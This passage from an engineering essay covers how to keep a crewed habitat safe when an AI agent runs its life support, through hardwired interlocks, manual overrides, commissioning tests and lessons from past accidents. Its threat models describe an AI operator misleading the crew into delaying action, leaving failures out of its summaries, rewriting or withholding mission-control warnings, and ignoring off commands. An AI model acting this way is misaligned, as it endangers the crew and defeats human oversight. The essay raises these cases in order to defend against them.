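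In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 of the programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification that all the agents worked from.

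Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the groups never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that figure was below 30 per cent.

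None of these experiments had two agents running a plant or included an attacker. An attacker would probably increase the correlation, because one misleading message can reach both models. The operator can also mislead the checker by explaining its command convincingly. In Habdank's habitat experiment, some agents shut down life support after reading misleading text from a peer, and an operator's explanation would look to a checker like a message from a peer.

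The checker should therefore receive only the proposed command and readings from its own sensors, with no messages, maintenance notes or explanations. It should also run on a separate computer with its own power supply. In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position by authorities and their technical advisers in nine countries, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software warns that running supposedly independent applications on one platform can undo their independence. The task force says its positions still apply to artificial intelligence.

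Gorbett and colleagues offer an inexpensive way to catch some shared mistakes. The habitat's software could ask both models whether carbon dioxide is above 0.8 kPa, and separately whether it is at or below 0.8 kPa. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing the true level. But if both consistently give the same wrong answer, the test misses the error. A gas sensor would measure carbon dioxide directly, so the method is more useful for judgements that no instrument can make, such as whether a fire report is credible.

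Nuclear regulators are cautious even about ordinary software. ONR says it "remains an open question" whether two complex computer systems are independent enough to justify multiplying their reliability figures. It accepts no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for a single computer-based safety system, and where a plant needs higher reliability, it normally expects a simple hardware system as the second layer. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England required a figure of one failure in ten million. Its designers reached this by multiplying 1 in 1,000 for the primary protection by 1 in 10,000 for the secondary, relying on the secondary being simple hardware.

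The habitat's designer should not count a second AI model as protection when calculating whether the crew would survive a dangerous command. The second model may still be worth having, because it could stop many bad commands before they reach an interlock and can judge situations too complicated for a relay. If there is room for only one more layer, a relay with its own sensor and battery is better, because a message that misleads both models has no effect on it.

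## Manual override and who has the last word

The habitat's automatic protection can fail, or act when it should not, if a relay welds shut or someone gives a fallback controller the wrong setpoint. The four crew members then have to take over. Whether a switch on a panel lets them do that depends on the wiring behind it.

### Four levels of override

Suppose the AI operator has set a carbon dioxide removal unit to zero power and a crew member wants it running. She can ask for it by voice or on a touchscreen, and software then has to carry out the request. She can press a physical button that signals a computer, which determines the response. She can turn a changeover switch that disconnects the unit from the computer and connects it to the fallback controller or a fixed supply. Or she can work the equipment directly, by opening a valve or cranking a fan.

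| Means of override | What has to work | If the AI operator is the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the software | Screen, network and AI operator | Fails if the operator ignores or misreads the request |
| Button that software reads | Button, wire and the program that reads it | Works only if the operator cannot change or overrule that program |
| Switch that cuts the software out | Switch, power and something to take over | Works |
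| Valve or crank turned by hand | The part itself, and a person who can reach and move it | Works |

The button is the easiest manual override to misjudge. If a separate safety computer reads it, and the AI operator cannot reprogram that computer, the button may be sound. If the AI operator's own computer reads it, pressing the button only makes a request that the AI can refuse. A designer can tell the difference by having the AI operator command "off" while someone presses "on". Testing with the AI's computer switched off is easier, but would miss a button that works only when the AI isn't commanding the opposite.

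Cutting out the software does not help if the crew then cannot move the equipment. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor, and 346 people died in the crashes. The pilots of the second aircraft used the cut-out switches, which disconnected the motor the software was driving. They then had to adjust the tail with a hand wheel, but at that speed the air pressed on the tail so hard that they could not turn the wheel. They reconnected the motor, and the software pushed the nose down again.

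The crew could fail to close the habitat's vent valve in the same way. At 55 kPa, the air pushes on a disc 10 cm across with about 430 newtons, the weight of 44 kg. If the disc sits outside the hull, a crew member has to pull it shut against that force, perhaps while floating. The air helps to close a disc on the cabin side.

### What the buttons in crewed capsules do

SpaceX's Crew Dragon flies itself, and its crew use touchscreens for most tasks. A row of physical buttons under the screens lets the crew leave orbit, control the fire suppression system and deploy the parachutes, according to Spaceflight Now's *Dragon astronauts name their spacecraft Endeavour, complete first manual flight test* (2020). The Drive's *The SpaceX Dragon Capsule Has Controls Like a Tesla* describes the buttons as mostly backups in case the touchscreens fail. An astronaut can also pull and twist a handle to fire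 the escape engines. Neither account describes the wiring. A button that works when a touchscreen fails may not work when the computer behind it fails, so a buyer of similar equipment should ask for the circuit diagram.

The crew of Boeing's Starliner capsule found out in June 2024 how much manual control can depend on software. Starliner has hand controllers, and Boeing (2024) described the commander as able to "take over the decisions from the flight computers". As the capsule approached the International Space Station, its fault-detection software shut off five thrusters. The Space Review recounts that Starliner could no longer move forward towards the station and that its control of pitch and yaw was degraded. The commander, Butch Wilmore, was flying by hand, but his controller could not fire the thrusters that the software had shut off.

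Wilmore let go of the controls while mission control restarted the affected systems remotely, according to Xataka On's *Once-Stranded Astronaut Says That NASA Went Against the Protocol to Save Them*. That brought back four of the five thrusters, and the capsule docked. The software had some reason to shut the thrusters down, since NASA's investigators think vapour in the propellant and deformed valve seals had weakened them, but it protected individual thrusters when the crew needed the thrust more. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* reports that the investigators also concluded that the manual flying did not specifically contribute to the shutdowns.

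The habitat's removal units could have the same weakness. If a program shuts down a unit whose motor draws too much current, it can still cut the power when the crew uses a changeover switch upstream of it. The switch has to connect downstream of the program, with only the fuses between the switch and the motor.

### NASA's rule and its exception

NASA requires human-rated spacecraft to let the crew manually override high-level automation, including automatic aborts and mode changes, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophic event.

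The exception exists because a handover takes time, and for part of that time nobody may be fully in control. NASA's standard therefore does not require manual steering during roughly the first 30 km of a launch if the rocket has too little structural margin to make it worthwhile. Someone who disconnects a patient from a ventilator before picking up the hand-squeezed bag creates a similar gap. In the habitat, cutting power to a removal unit while its valves are switching between cabin and space could leave a bed partly open to both. A spring that completes the movement would remove both that danger and the need for an exception.

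The AI operator must not decide when the exception applies. NASA leaves that decision to the programme's managers and technical authorities, who make it before flight and record it in the certification plan. If the habitat's designer told the AI to refuse any override it considered dangerous, the AI could veto any override.

*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) applies the same rule to missions beyond low Earth orbit. For steering, both documents reject a design that only lets the crew choose among options from the automatic guidance. They advise that the most robust design is an independent control system that bypasses the failed one. By the same reasoning, an AI operator that offers the crew only 40 or 60 per cent fan speed has not given them manual control, because they may want 100 per cent.

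NASA's *Crew Interfaces* extends the principle to automation generally. People must be able to override or shut down automated systems safely, and if the automation signals for a person to take over and nobody does, it must keep the craft safe. These requirements do not apply when the time to effect is too short for a person to intervene successfully. Crews must also be able to start emergency responses without using a display, for example with a fixed button on a panel. This is useful, but a button that bypasses the display may still feed the same computer.

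### Nuclear control rooms and ships

American nuclear regulators are more specific about where a manual control should connect. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) sets out the current policy for plants that install digital safety systems. The main control room must have displays and manual controls for the critical safety functions, such as stopping the chain reaction and removing heat from the core. These displays and controls must be independent of the digital system and different enough from it that the same fault is unlikely to disable both.

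The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells its reviewers to check that the manual controls connect downstream of any equipment the fault could affect. Reviewers also look for evidence that operators can carry out the manual action reliably and in time, with written procedures and training. They give no credit for a switch that works electrically if the operator would reach it too late.

The policy does not require these controls to be hardwired, and applicants may propose another approach that is equally safe. That flexibility makes sense for design errors, because a different kind of computer is unlikely to contain the same error. A different computer gives less protection against an AI operator that can write code, since the AI could attack each computer in a different way. The habitat's manual controls should therefore be hardwired, even though a reactor's need not be.

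Ships have had similar rules for decades. *Manual alternate control systems* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1988) requires the manual controls for a US ship's automated vital systems to work after the automatic system fails, be easy to reach and be suitable for prolonged use. It also requires a manual control at the engine itself if the ship's officers control its propulsion from the bridge.

The manual controls must also be able to override interlocks where applicable. On a ship drifting towards rocks, an engineer may be right to override a low-oil-pressure trip even if doing so ruins the engine. In the habitat, an AI operator could exploit the same provision by persuading someone to override an interlock.

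### Laws on returning AI-run infrastructure to human control

Montana came close to requiring a manual override for infrastructure that AI controls. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to test a plan, including a fallback mechanism, for running the facility without the AI.

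Legislators removed both duties before passing the bill, which MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes as softening the regulation. The current law, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only that the operator develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, taking account of a recognised framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. A Montana water company could therefore comply without any manual valves.

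The law's scope is also uncertain. The version that passed, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), applies to AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but does not define the term. It exempts some systems that communicate in natural language to give information or recommendations, if they have an acceptable use policy. That exemption could cover a chatbot that advises plant staff but probably not an agent that switches pumps on and off, though the wording is ambiguous.

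Other proposals follow the weaker version. A committee draft of the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* calls for risk management policies for AI-controlled infrastructure. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill for other states to copy, also refers to such a policy.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for people to be able to interrupt any AI system the Act classes as high-risk, using a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For life support, the crew also need something else to run the equipment once the AI has stopped.

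### USS Thresher and the emergency ballast blow

Submarines have a powerful manual override called the emergency blow. A submerged boat carries seawater in its ballast tanks. In an emergency, the crew open valves by hand to release compressed air into the tanks, which drives the water out and makes the boat light enough to rise. The air is already compressed and stored in flasks, so the blow does not depend on the reactor or a computer.

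Each flask of compressed air displaces less water as the boat goes deeper. At 400 metres, the sea pressure is about 41 bar. Ignoring cooling, air from a one-cubic-metre flask at 310 bar would expand to about 7.5 cubic metres. One cubic metre stays in the flask, so the air pushes out about 6.5 cubic metres of water and adds about 6.7 tonnes of lift. Near the surface, the same flask could displace about 300 cubic metres. A blow that works in a shallow test may therefore be too weak for a boat flooding at depth, where it is needed most.

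On 10 April 1963, the American submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving trial, killing all 129 people on board. The crew had reported minor difficulties and said they were trying to blow the ballast tanks. A naval court of inquiry thought a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed, letting in water that caused electrical faults and shut down the reactor. Some later analysts argue that an electrical failure came first. In either case, the submarine lost propulsion, and blowing the tanks did not bring it to the surface.

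Tests on a sister ship, USS Tinosa, suggested why. Air cools as it expands, and moisture in the air froze on the strainers that kept dirt out of the valves. The ice blocked the pipes after about half a minute. The override had its own energy and needed no software, but it shared damp air and narrow pipes with the ordinary system. Nobody had tried a full blow under realistic conditions.

The US Navy set up its SUBSAFE programme within two months. The programme deliberately covers only keeping the sea out of the hull and making sure the boat can recover if water gets in. For everything within that scope, the Navy requires documentary proof of the materials and the work, and withholds certification without it. The Navy also added a separate emergency blow system with a more direct path to the tanks, and controls that let the crew shut seawater valves from a central position without going to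 the flooded compartment.

Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Better designs and training must account for some of the improvement, but the record still strongly supports holding a short list of parts to a much higher standard. For the habitat, that list would include the changeover switch, the hand valves, the canisters and the hull.

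An emergency blow is also dangerous because the crew can't easily stop the ascent. In 2001, USS Greeneville performed one as a demonstration for civilian guests after an inadequate search of the surface. It came up under the Ehime Maru, a Japanese fisheries training ship, and killed nine people on that ship.

### Whether there is time

An override works only if the crew can finish it before the harm becomes irreversible:

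$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{reach}} + t_{\text{act}} < T$$

Here *T* is the time to effect. The crew of Soyuz 11 had a manual override but not enough time to use it. When their capsule separated from the rest of the spacecraft on 30 June 1971, the shock opened a ventilation valve that should have opened only near the ground. The three cosmonauts were not wearing pressure suits. They could close the valve by hand, but they first had to find the leak, and closing the valve then took, by most estimates, between half a minute and a minute. They lost the ability to act before they could finish. Later Soyuz crews wore pressure suits for launch and landing, which left room for only two people until designers revised the capsule.

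The next table applies the inequality to failures from the earlier list of times to effect. The response times are rough assumptions for a trained crew who are awake and have an alarm independent of the AI operator.

| Failure | Time to effect | Time to notice | Time to decide, reach and act | Is an override realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm vent valve opens | 27 seconds | 5 seconds | 45 seconds | No |
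| Ventilator stops | About 1 minute | 10 seconds | 40 seconds | Only with someone close by |
| 5 cm hole in the hull | 107 seconds | 5 seconds | 65 seconds | Only near the hatch |
| Cooling stops | At least 43 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | Yes |
| Fans stop, all crew in one compartment | 3 hours | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | Yes |
| Carbon dioxide removal stops | 15 hours | 5.6 hours, with an alarm at 1 kPa | 1 hour | Yes |

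If the crew are asleep and need a minute to wake and get moving, they cannot respond to the hull breach in time. In the slow cases, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the crew notice the problem. Carbon dioxide takes 5.6 hours to climb from 0.4 to 1 kPa at the average rate, and the crew then have another 9.3 hours before it reaches 2 kPa. If the alarm doesn't sound, all 15 hours may pass without the crew knowing that anything is wrong.

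### Three Mile Island: overriding automation that was right

A crew with plenty of time can still make things worse by using an override. On 28 March 1979, unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to release pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds but stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

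About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began to inject water into the reactor. This was the right response, because the reactor was losing water. But steam forming elsewhere was pushing up the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. The operators saw the level rising. Their training had emphasised the danger of letting that tank fill completely, so they sharply cut the flow from the pumps, and about half the core melted.

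A lamp on the control panel showed only whether the control system was sending power to hold the relief valve open. When it went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. A vent valve lamp in the habitat would have the same defect if it were wired to the relay, so it should be wired to a contact that the valve physically presses when it closes.

After the accident, the regulator told plants to keep emergency cooling running until specific measurements showed it was safe to stop, including that the water was well below boiling. Operators could still intervene, but they had to check more than one reading first. A similar rule could require the habitat's crew to confirm low carbon dioxide on two instruments with no connection to the AI operator before shutting down a removal unit that a trip has started.

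### Lost skill, bad air and a persuasive operator

People who rarely do a job by hand become worse at it. NASA warns in its crew interface requirements that higher levels of automation can improve performance and reduce workload while also reducing the crew's skill and awareness of what the system is doing. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little training in flying by hand at high altitude, pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft. Less than five minutes later it hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

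The habitat's crew could run the plant by hand for one day a month. The plant would be less efficient that day, and the crew's mistakes would add some risk, but carbon dioxide levels change slowly enough for the crew to correct most mistakes. Practicing this way is also better than learning during an emergency. A simpler manual mode needs less practice, which is another reason for the changeover switch to start a fixed program instead of leaving the crew to adjust fan speeds.

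Bad air also impairs the people who have to recognise it. In 2005, the crew of Helios Airways flight 522 took off from Cyprus with the cabin pressurisation set to manual. When the warning horn sounded, they mistook it for another warning with the same sound. As the aircraft climbed, they discussed the problem with an engineer on the ground until they lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. All 121 people on board died.

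The horn was meant to make the pilots put on their masks, which they could do without diagnosing the problem. The habitat should likewise have a distinct sound for bad air, and when the crew hear it they should take a few fixed actions before discussing the cause. Someone with a headache and slowed thinking can put on a mask and turn one large handle, but may not manage a 12-step procedure.

An AI operator may control what people know, which is a difficulty none of these crews faced. If the crew learn about the air only through its summaries, it can hide a failure by leaving something out. If it also handles the radio, it can withhold or rewrite a warning from mission control. The separate lamps and alarms described in earlier sections warn the crew about air failures, but the crew also need a voice link to the ground that does not pass through the AI. Mission control's own override has the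 same problem if the "off" command travels through the AI operator's computer, because the AI can ignore it.

Even after the crew notice a fault, the agent can persuade them to wait. Suppose carbon dioxide removal has stopped, the fallback relay has stuck, and the alarm sounds at 1 kPa. The agent tells the crew that the sensor is drifting and offers to recalibrate it at its next shift in four hours. Four hours later, it gives another plausible reason and asks for four more. Eight hours after the alarm, the carbon dioxide level is about 1.86 kPa, and the crew have 1.3 hours left. The agent need not be malicious, since one misled by a wrong log entry would tell the crew much the same thing.

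Some evidence suggests that people defer to machines under pressure. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech filled a corridor with artificial smoke, set off a fire alarm and had a robot guide people towards an exit. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just watched it perform badly as a guide. The experiment was short and the participants did not know the building, so it may exaggerate how much a trained crew would defer to an agent they had worked with for months. But that familiarity could also make the crew trust the agent more.

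The AI operator may be better at arguing than a tired person is, so the crew cannot rely on out-arguing it. They can instead agree before the mission that whoever hears the bad-air alarm turns the changeover switch before asking questions. A needless changeover wastes some power. Returning control to the AI operator should be harder, and should require two people who have each read the separate instruments.

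### Who should win a conflict

The wiring must determine which command prevails when the AI operator, a fixed trip and a person give conflicting ones. NASA's crew interface requirements favour the person, who must remain in ultimate control of the vehicle throughout the mission. This helps in situations the designers did not foresee. But people can misuse that authority, as the operators at Three Mile Island did, and an AI agent in the habitat could persuade someone to use it on the agent's behalf.

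In a nuclear plant, protective commands take priority over other functions that use the same equipment. Persuasion cannot delay a trip, but a trip can be wrong in circumstances its designers did not anticipate, as happened with the valves at Fukushima. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges that some components have more than one safe state, and asks reviewers to consider whether the priority scheme covers all of those states.

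The strongest argument for giving the machine the last word is that people may be unable to act. Some F-16 fighters have a system that pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground, and it has saved pilots who had blacked out. A habitat's crew could also be unconscious when the oxygen needs to be turned up. But the F-16 system follows fixed rules for one narrow danger, and the pilot can override it. The example therefore supports installing a good automatic safety trip more than it supports giving a language model the last word.

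For many functions, the designer can avoid choosing a permanent winner by giving priority to the safer command, whoever sends it. For a removal unit, the circuit would be

$$\text{run} = (A \lor T \lor P) \land \lnot L$$

where *A* is an "on" command from the AI operator, *T* is the trip and *P* is a crew member's switch. The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". *L* is the isolating switch that a crew member locks open before repairing the unit. Any one of the three can start the unit, so an "off" from the AI operator has no effect while the trip or a person wants it running. The vent valve needs the opposite logic, in which any one of them can keep it closed.

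| Function | Command that wins | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide removal | Run | A crew member at the unit, with the isolating switch |
| Vent valve | Stay closed | Nobody, until the hatches are latched and a person has turned both the key and the hand valve |
| Oxygen supply from the tank | Shut, above the trip point | Nobody, because the cabin holds two days' supply |
| Fans during smoke | Stop | The clockwork timer, after an hour, or a crew member sooner |
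| Control of the plant | Fallback controller | Two crew members, who can return control to the AI operator |

The table also shows when the crew should be able to override a trip. If a false oxygen trip shuts the tank valve, the crew have two days to find the bad sensor, so they do not need an override, and without one, an agent cannot persuade them to use it. A false trip that closes a hatch with someone on the wrong side could kill within minutes, so it needs an override at the hatch, where the crew member using it can see the sensor's error.

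Under this arrangement, if bad air confuses the crew and they lock out both removal units, the AI operator cannot turn the units back on, even though it may be the only one that understands the mistake. It can still sound an alarm, explain the problem and start any other equipment that is safe to run. Letting it override the locks would help in that rare case, but would endanger anyone repairing a unit.

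## Testing the separation and keeping it intact in service

The interlocks protect the crew only if the builders wired them as drawn and nobody changes them afterwards. Engineers check the wiring during commissioning, the tests a plant has to pass before anyone depends on it. Keeping the wiring intact takes firm rules about who may disable a device and regular tests for as long as people live in the habitat.

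### A commissioning sequence for the example habitat

Before testing anything, two people should trace every interlock wire and compare it with the drawings. In a worked example from NASA's *Software Safety Analysis*, a hazard report lists three independent sensors on a spacecraft for detecting that the rocket's nose cover has come off. Tracing the signals shows that two of them pass through the same converter, so one fault could disable both sensors. The engineers then have to change the design or correct the report.

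The tests can then follow in this order, with the carbon dioxide trip set at 1 kPa.

| Test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the AI operator for 24 hours | The fallback controller takes over within a minute, and carbon dioxide averages less than 0.5 kPa |
| Send every forbidden command | The vent motor gets no current, the small fans keep running, and one removal unit keeps at least half its output |
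| Open the main breaker for 12 hours | Every spring-loaded valve moves to its safe position, the alarms work, and one canister with its fan holds carbon dioxide below 1 kPa |
| Make one sensor read falsely | The second removal unit still starts, at between 0.9 and 1.1 kPa |
| Live on the backups for seven days | The crew keep the air within limits without outside help, and respond to a surprise alarm at night within five minutes |

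Engineers wearing breathing masks can run the first four tests before the crew move in. They can imitate the breathing of four people by releasing carbon dioxide from a bottle at 173 grams an hour. The cabin should be at 55 kPa with a vacuum outside, because HSE advises testing protective systems under the conditions expected when they trip. A valve that moves freely with equal pressure on both sides may stick when cabin air pushes on it. USS Thresher's crew died partly because nobody had tried the emergency blow under realistic conditions.

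During these four tests, a simple program should stand in for the AI operator, connected where the agent's computer normally plugs in. The model might refuse to send forbidden commands, which would leave the wiring untested. The vent valve's relay and the five items the agent can switch have 64 on-off combinations, which the program can work through in 16 hours at 15 minutes each. It should then try settings such as 1 per cent, switch equipment on and off repeatedly, and send nothing at all.

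The team should hold the worst combination, with everything commanded off, for longer than 15 minutes. If the wired minimum works, carbon dioxide climbs from 0.4 to just under 0.8 kPa in a day. It passes 0.5 kPa after about two hours, which starts the 24-hour timer, so the second removal unit should turn on after about 26 hours. A test that runs past that point checks both the minimum and the timer.

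To test the vent valve, the engineers shut the hand valve and measure the current to the motor. The three electrical breaks can be open or closed in eight combinations, and current should flow only when all three are closed. They must include that combination, because a meter that reads zero in all eight may be disconnected.

NASA's guide warns that a software script can bundle several commands and remove every inhibit at once. It tells engineers to search all stored scripts, including those written only for testing. An AI operator can write a new script after the search, so the habitat's wiring has to withstand any combination of commands. One example test in the guide restarts a flight computer during a simulated ascent to check that dangerous equipment is unpowered afterward. The habitat's team should restart each computer in turn while the removal units are running.

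To test the response to a false reading, engineers replace the controller's carbon dioxide sensor with a small circuit that always signals 0.3 kPa. They then release about 1 kg of carbon dioxide from a bottle, which raises the cabin level from 0.4 to 1 kPa while the controller still receives a normal reading. They repeat the test with a false reading from each interlock's sensor in turn.

The battery test takes longer than the 12 hours without main power. HSE says a test should confirm that reserve supplies are large enough, and the habitat's alarms have to run on batteries for five days. The team can disconnect the chargers for that long and replace each horn with a resistor, so the equipment draws its full 10 watts without the noise.

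The crew then spend a week with the AI operator unplugged. For the last two days, they also switch off the oxygen generator. The mechanical regulator should open after about 17 hours, and the tank should lose about 4 kg of oxygen by the end. A much larger loss would suggest a leak, and a much smaller one a stuck regulator. Someone outside also sets off the bad-air alarm one night without warning. A shorter trial could check the equipment, but a week gives people time to get annoyed enough by a noisy fan or an awkward switch to disable it.

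Testing with the real AI operator comes last. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise moving an AI system to a live plant only after enough testing elsewhere. On a test rig, the team could give the AI a day to find a way of stopping both removal units. It might find a port that the designers missed. If it finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the separation holds, since a later model might succeed.

### Why a test has to run from the sensor to the valve

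After commissioning, the crew need proof tests, periodic checks for hidden failures such as a welded relay. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives several reasons why these tests miss some failures. Testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder would use it up. Other parts cannot be tested in the usual way while the plant is running, or testing them would expose the tester to another danger. Sometimes the method cannot reveal a particular fault, such as a dead channel whose backup is still working.

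The effect of an incomplete test is easy to calculate. Suppose it can find a share *c* of the hidden failures, and the rest remain until someone replaces the device after a time *T*. Extending the earlier test-interval formula, the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) becomes

$$\text{PFD} = c\,\frac{\lambda\tau}{2} + (1-c)\,\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

A device with one dangerous failure per million hours and a complete test every year has a 1 in 230 chance of failing when needed. If the test finds only 70 per cent of the failures and the device stays in service for ten years, the chance is about 1 in 62. Most of that risk comes from faults the test misses.

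Pressing a "test" button on an alarm panel usually checks only the horn and some of the electronics. HSE says that actuators are often the least reliable part of a trip. A test of the habitat's carbon dioxide trip should therefore start with gas and end with clean air:

1. A crew member puts a hood over the sensor and feeds in gas containing 2.2 per cent carbon dioxide, which is 1.2 kPa at the cabin's pressure.
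2. The sensor's contact operates the relay, and the second removal unit starts.
3. The vane in the air duct shows that air is moving.
4. A portable meter shows less carbon dioxide in the air leaving the unit than in the air entering it.

The last step would reveal a bed that is full or can no longer absorb the gas, which the first three would not detect. The crew should also record how long the whole response takes, because the trip point allows only 15 minutes for the unit to start and take effect.

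The crew can test the motor-driven vent valve completely by first shutting the hand valve in series with it. They can then open and close the vent valve fully and lose only the air in the pipe between the two valves. Without the hand valve, they could move the vent valve only slightly. HSE accepts that such partial movement can reveal some faults in a shut-off valve, but does not count it as a proof test.

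Testing more often finds failures sooner, but it also takes the trip out of service more often. If each test disables it for *h* hours, the two risks add up to λτ/2 + *h*/τ, which is smallest when

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda}}$$

With the same failure rate, a one-hour test is best done about every two months, which gives an average chance of failure of 1 in 700. An eight-hour test is best done every five and a half months, and the chance rises to 1 in 250. Designing a quick test is therefore worth some effort. The calculation holds only if the test finds every fault and the crew disconnect the AI operator's commands during the test.

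HSE's rule of thumb is to test a trip about ten times as often as it is needed, so a trip needed once a year should be tested about every five weeks. If an AI operator sends a dangerous command every day, the rule would require a test about every two and a half hours, and nobody can test a gas sensor that often. The second interlock and the wired minimum have to cover that case.

Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* describes a procedure that begins with permits and notifications. The steps after the test include documenting the results, putting the system back in service and comparing the results with earlier ones. A mistake in returning a device to service helped cause one of the largest fires in peacetime Britain, at an English fuel depot.

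### Buncefield: the missing padlock

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol at the Buncefield oil depot near Hemel Hempstead. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account of the causes, describes two separate protections against overfilling. A gauge displayed the tank's level in the control room and had three alarms. An independent switch, set above those alarm levels, should have sounded another alarm and closed the valves automatically.

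The gauge stuck at 03:05, so its three alarms stayed silent as the tank filled. The independent switch didn't work either. Petrol began to overflow at about 05:37 and formed a vapour cloud roughly 360 metres across. Shortly after 06:00, someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started the firewater pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, perhaps because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

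The switch had a lever for testing. Raising it simulated a full tank, and returning it to horizontal put the switch back in service. The manufacturer also sold the design for detecting low levels, which needed a third position, below horizontal. On a switch meant to detect high levels, the lower position served no purpose and disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer did not explain this to the installers, who seem to have thought the lock was meant to prevent tampering. They left it off, so after a test the lever could stay in or fall into the lower position.

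Testing could therefore leave the switch disabled. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the tank's original switch from the early 1980s could not be tested at all, so being able to test the new one was still an improvement. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal. This is better than a padlock, which someone has to remember to put back.

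The gauge had already stuck 14 times in just over three months, and supervisors had logged only some of these failures. Sometimes they freed the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle. One supervisor asked for a backup switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, reports that maintenance tests showed the switch working, but operating staff said it did not work.

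The tank display also had an on-screen red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and several supervisors did not know this. Everyone in the control room could change any setting on the gauging system, including the alarm levels, though the regulators found no sign that this contributed to the accident. Independent auditors had checked whether the site's safety systems existed, but not whether they worked or whether anyone used them.

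The habitat's test hood could cause the same kind of failure if someone left it over the sensor. To prevent this, the designer can make the hood too deep for the cabinet door to close over it, and add a lamp that stays lit until the door shuts and presses a contact. Once the hood is off, a second crew member should breathe into the sensor to confirm quickly that it can detect carbon dioxide again.

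### How often people defeat machine guards

People disabled a protective device at Buncefield without realising it, but people in factories often do so deliberately. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, studied this in Germany with two questionnaires. A general questionnaire asked safety experts how often people tampered with protective devices, and a second recorded the details of about 200 cases. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, report that 940 experts returned the general questionnaire. On average, they estimated that 14 per cent of devices in metalworking firms were permanently defeated and 23 per cent temporarily.

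A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, covers many industries. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022. Nearly 70 per cent were safety professionals, and most of the rest had some responsibility for safety.

| Question | Answer in 2020–2022 |
|---|---|
| Machines with safeguards permanently defeated | 10% |
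| Machines with safeguards temporarily defeated | 17.2% |
| Both together, in wood and metal firms | 39.6% |
| Respondents who knew of an accident caused by this | 25.7% |
| Respondents who knew of a case that a manager was aware of | 50.7% |

These figures are estimates by safety staff, not counts from inspections. DGUV recruited people through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so those who worried about the problem may have been more likely to answer. The fall from the earlier 37 per cent to a total of 27.2 per cent may not reflect an improvement, because the first survey covered devices in metalworking and the second covered machines in all sectors. The answers from wood and metal firms show no sign of improvement. Still, 57 per cent of respondents thought the practice had declined over ten years, and 19 per cent thought it had grown.

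Most workers who defeated safeguards had a practical reason. Sixty-three per cent of respondents said people did so most often when troubleshooting, 52 per cent named setting up and adjusting a machine, and 51 per cent named repairs. Workers doing these jobs need to see the machine move, and a closed guard blocks their view. Lüken and colleagues found that some machines could not run in certain special modes unless someone defeated the guard. Defeating it also let people work faster, often without consequences, and operators rated the added danger much lower than inspectors did.

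Respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines had defeated safeguards where managers tolerated the practice, compared with 23 per cent elsewhere. Respondents in workplaces that tolerated it were also twice as likely to report an accident. The same people answered all the questions, so some of this link may come from respondents who viewed everything about their firm negatively. Still, workers plausibly copy what their managers accept.

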